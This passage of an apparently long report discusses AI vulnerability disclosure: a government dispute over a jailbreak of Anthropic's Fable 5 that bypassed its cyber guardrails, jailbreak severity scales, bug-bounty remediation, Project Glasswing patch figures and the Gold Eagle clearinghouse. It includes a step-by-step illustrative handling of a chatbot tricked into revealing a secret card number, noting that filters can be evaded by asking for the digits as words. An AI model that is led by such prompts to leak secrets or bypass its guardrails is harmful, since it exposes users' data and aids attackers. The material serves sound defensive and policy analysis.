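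The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government got the fix it had asked for, but Anthropic continued to describe the finding as minor, and they never settled whether the behaviour had been a flaw.

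### Whether agreed categories would have helped

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It uses "flaw" to cover security vulnerabilities, safety problems and other harms. Researchers would follow standard rules and submit standard reports. Developers would accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's.

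Under this system, OpenAI would have accepted jailbreak reports in 2023 through a proper disclosure programme, which would have been better than a form, though it need not have paid for them. But agreed categories would not have answered Moussouris's objection, because they determine which reports a company accepts, and she was complaining about secrecy from the public afterwards.

A standard report would have helped more with Fable 5. Officials learned of the finding at least partly through conversations with Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics. A written account of the technique, the results and how other models performed would have given everyone the same facts. It would also have depended less on trust in one reviewer. That mattered because, according to a source who spoke to Axios, the administration viewed the expert Anthropic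 had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

Sharing the report with other developers would have raised the question of whether their models had the same flaw. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. If the behaviour is a flaw because it involves getting past a guardrail, Fable 5 had a flaw and those models did not, only because Anthropic had tried to block something its competitors allowed. Under that definition, a developer with stricter guardrails would accumulate more reported flaws than a careless one.

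Anthropic has since drafted categories of its own. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
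| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The Amazon finding could fit any of the last three categories. Repairing known vulnerabilities is benign, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk, and producing an exploit is high-risk. With only these categories to go by, people would probably have argued instead about which part of the work mattered most.

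Anthropic's accompanying severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, would have been more decisive. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need and how easily others could obtain them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The Amazon finding would presumably score 0, because many other models could do the same.

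That result would be convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the draft after the dispute. It would also depend on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak lets a model discover Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it. A memory error does not normally become less severe because other companies' software has the same one.

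The scale would not fully answer the government's concern either. According to Luta Security, the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Success on such code is weak evidence of what the technique could do against difficult, unknown flaws, which are the main reason to worry about Mythos. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A more convincing test would try it on flaws that Mythos can find but weaker models cannot.

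Agreement on categories can also do harm if the categories are bad. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of "intrusion software". Moussouris recalls that the wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and that it took years to win exemptions for defenders. A rule that treated every exploit demonstration as a flaw in the model that produced it would repeat this mistake. Even with better wording, Anthropic and the government could agree that a jailbreak was minor and still disagree about whether the model should stay on sale while others looked for a worse jailbreak.

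## Whether anyone fixes what is found

Moussouris argues that finding flaws improves security only if somebody repairs them and learns from them. If a bank's customer can read a stranger's statement by changing a number in the page's web address, the bank can add a permission check to that page and close the report. Or it can look for every other page with the same weakness and change its software so that new pages check permissions by default. Moussouris told Wittes and colleagues that many organisations with bug bounties only fix the reported flaw, which she calls "bug bounty Botox" because "you're only pretty on the outside".

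People who favour starting with a bounty reply that it is a cheap way for an inexperienced organisation to find its worst problems, and that it can build from there. Moussouris agrees that a bounty will turn up the most obvious flaws, but says organisations typically don't build on it. The platforms that run bounties are partly responsible, because they leave all the repair work to the customer. She told Computer Weekly that her company often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs", sometimes at publicly traded companies with plenty of security staff, so lack of money doesn't fully explain the problem.

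### Clubhouse and Zoom

Moussouris found a flaw in Clubhouse, an app for live group conversations, while installing it on a new phone. Her old phone was still connected to a conversation. When she used the new phone to leave, the old one stayed connected but she disappeared from view. She could still listen and talk, and the administrators could not remove her.

Moussouris needed several weeks to find the right contact at Clubhouse and get a reply from a person, who told her to register with the company's bounty platform. She refused, because registering would have required her to keep quiet about the flaw until Clubhouse fixed it. Eventually she spoke to a co-founder, who was handling security himself. The company had five employees and no security team, though it had 10 million users, $100 million from investors and a bounty program.

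Clubhouse released a patch that stopped her two-phone method. She suspected that someone could still get in by writing software to connect directly to the company's servers, but she did not test this and wrote only that the problem appeared to be mitigated. After she published, other people told her they had reported the same flaw, some of them nearly a year earlier, and that Clubhouse had ignored them.

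Zoom was much larger and used both major bounty platforms, but it could not keep up with the valid reports. It had already asked Luta Security for help when the pandemic began and the number of reports rose sharply. Moussouris says Luta cut the backlog by 40% in about 10 weeks by getting many of the flaws fixed, and left Zoom with processes for handling new ones.

Both accounts are her own, although she mentions that Wired also covered the Clubhouse flaw. Zoom was her company's client, and the 40% figure does not show how serious the repaired flaws were or whether the backlog stayed down. Two companies are also too few to show how common the problem is. In Hack the Pentagon, the department fixed everything within about six weeks, which suggests that a bounty can work well if someone has arranged for the repairs.

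### One AI finding from report to repair

Bond reported in *How easy is it to make the AI behind chatbots go rogue?* that the companies would use data from the 2023 DEF CON contest to make their systems safer. That left open what would happen to any particular finding, such as Ben Bowman's extraction of a secret credit card number.

Suppose the same thing happened with an online shop's customer-service chatbot. The steps below illustrate how the shop could handle it, and do not describe what any company at DEF CON did.

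1. Triage: staff repeat the attack in, say, 50 new conversations, because a chatbot that leaks the number once may refuse the next time. They check whether earlier reports describe the same leak in different words. The report is valid, since the shop had told the chatbot to keep the number secret.
2. Severity: the number at DEF CON was planted, so it was worthless to a thief. In the shop, a customer who extracts their own card number does little harm, but one who can extract a stranger's has found a serious flaw.
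3. Owner: the shop gave the chatbot access to the number, so it should lead the repair. It should also tell the company that supplied the model, whose other customers may be making the same mistake.
4. Fix: a filter that blocks anything resembling a card number is quick to add, but an attacker may get round it by asking for the digits as words. Moving the number to a payment system that the chatbot cannot read takes longer and is much more reliable.
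5. Retest: staff try the original attack and many variations, including other languages. They confirm that customers can still pay, and look for copies of the number in the chatbot's logs and saved memories.
6. Root cause: the developers had relied on an instruction to the model to do the job of an access control. They look for passwords and other secrets protected in the same way, and forbid the practice in future designs.
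7. Disclosure: the shop tells the finder what it has done, warns any customers whose numbers leaked, and publishes an account once the repair works.

A company that added the filter and stopped there would be a good example of bug bounty Botox. The full repair does not require retraining the model, because the mistake was in the software around it.

### What became of Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing is a much larger test of whether repairs keep up with discoveries. Moussouris's summary for TechFinitive says that about 23,000 candidate flaws yielded perhaps 1,500 valid ones, which makes the candidates sound less reliable than they were. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had examined only 1,752 candidates, all of which the model had rated as high or critical severity. They confirmed 1,587, or about nine in ten. Most of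 the other 21,000 were still awaiting review.

She was right that "valid" is a generous label. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the label covers duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The figures have since grown. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the number of flaws reported by May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November:

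| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Examined by reviewers | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | About 90 (Moussouris's figure) | 629 |

The maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had patched roughly 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The share rose even though the number of reports more than tripled, and it should rise further because some of the reports were recent. But most of the flaws were still unpatched, so Moussouris's basic point holds.

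Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear anything. Anthropic says many more confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Only 1,862 of the reports in November had gone through outside review, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without that review.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a bleaker account. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. That is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, though a flaw can get a CVE number before anyone patches it.

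VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a finding that repeats another of its own, so the jump is better evidence that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, and it lowered several totals in November for this reason. VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

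The importance of the unfixed flaws is harder to judge. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442, but many of Anthropic's other findings are still secret. Moussouris warns against ignoring minor flaws, because attackers can combine several into a serious attack. She expects sorting the growing number of genuine flaws to be the next big problem for organisations.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the figures. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. Anthropic now publishes details of a finding once the maintainer's deadline for fixing it has passed, so this objection should weaken as more deadlines pass.

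### Whether AI can do the repairs

Moussouris told Computer Weekly that AI finds and reports bugs more easily than it writes and tests patches. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

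AI has also become useful for repairs. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as maintainers had patched through Glasswing by November. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a larger number for Anthropic's own systems, though an "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability.

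Anthropic says the difference arose because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This seems right. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays staff to work on it. A volunteer has to understand the report, check that the patch does not break anything and release a new version, perhaps after a day at another job. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. So Moussouris is still right about the process as a whole, but the shortage of people to check and release patches now seems a bigger obstacle than AI's limited ability to write them.

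Sending maintainers more unchecked reports could make this worse. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of projects that ask for it and sends them the results without human review. VulnCheck reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. This is only one project, but its maintainers have to assess every report.

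Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes and that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. It will supply a patch or temporary workaround where it can, and agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update.

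Moussouris thinks Clubhouse listened to her partly because she said she would publish the flaw, but Clubhouse had the money to hire engineers. For a project with one tired volunteer, a shorter deadline may only let attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists. Anthropic has also found its current deadline hard to apply. Some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days.

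### When a model cannot be patched

These repairs all involve ordinary code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Engineers usually cannot tell which of those numbers produced a bad answer. They can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who uses it. These measures make the bad answer less common but seldom eliminate it, and they can make the model less useful. If remediation means correcting a fault and confirming that it is gone, AI companies will often be unable to do what Moussouris asks.

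She seemed to concede this when she wrote for Luta Security that the Fable 5 behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. This is consistent with her view that the behaviour was not a flaw and so needed no fix, though it looks awkward from someone who has spent years telling companies to fix what people report. But she overstated how hard the behaviour was to change. Within three weeks Anthropic had a filter that blocked the reported technique almost every time, but it also refused more harmless requests. The question was whether this partial fix was worth the extra refusals.

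Software projects often decide not to fix a known bug. Anthropic describes "won't fix" findings as real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to address, for instance because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. An AI company could make the same decision about a model's behaviour, as long as it wrote the decision down. The record should include how often the behaviour occurs, who accepted the risk, why the available fixes would do more harm than good, and what else limits the damage. It should also include when to reconsider, because a behaviour that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in a more capable one.

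This proposal would fit Moussouris's third demand, although it is an inference from her views. It would need a safeguard, since a company could mark every inconvenient report "won't fix" and ignore it. She objected to OpenAI's nondisclosure rule partly because she thinks the public should hear about flaws the company leaves unfixed, so she would presumably want such decisions published. Publishing a working way to get weapon instructions would be reckless, but a company could publish its reasons for leaving a flaw unfixed and show the details to an outside reviewer.

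Unlike most software vendors, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for every user at once. A Windows patch, by contrast, protects only the people who install it. This advantage disappears with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

### The government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order intended partly to organise the repair of ordinary software. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The Treasury was to consult the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities,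 confirm them, decide which were most urgent and help distribute patches. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, found the details sparse and the idea similar to Glasswing.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It could help most with triage. If three AI companies scan the same software, its maintainers may get three reports of each flaw. A shared body could combine the reports and say which flaws to fix first. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations prioritise.

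Gold Eagle does much less to get vulnerabilities fixed. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, with no requirement that companies fix anything. The executive order does tell officials to look for grant money, but the money is for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Maintainers already struggling with thousands of reports would probably prefer money for fixing the vulnerabilities.

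Collecting unfixed flaws in one place is also risky. Moussouris told Computer Weekly that as few people as possible should know about a flaw before there is a fix. She opposes the European Union's rules requiring companies to report vulnerabilities to governments early, and has warned the United States against copying them. Her objection applies less strongly to Gold Eagle because it is voluntary. But the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers, has a role in it, and at the launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

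The order defines the clearinghouse's work in terms of software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse could handle a flaw in the program that connects a chatbot to a customer database, but it has no stated role when a model gives dangerous answers. Reports of dangerous answers still go mainly to the company that made the model, which decides for itself whether to act.
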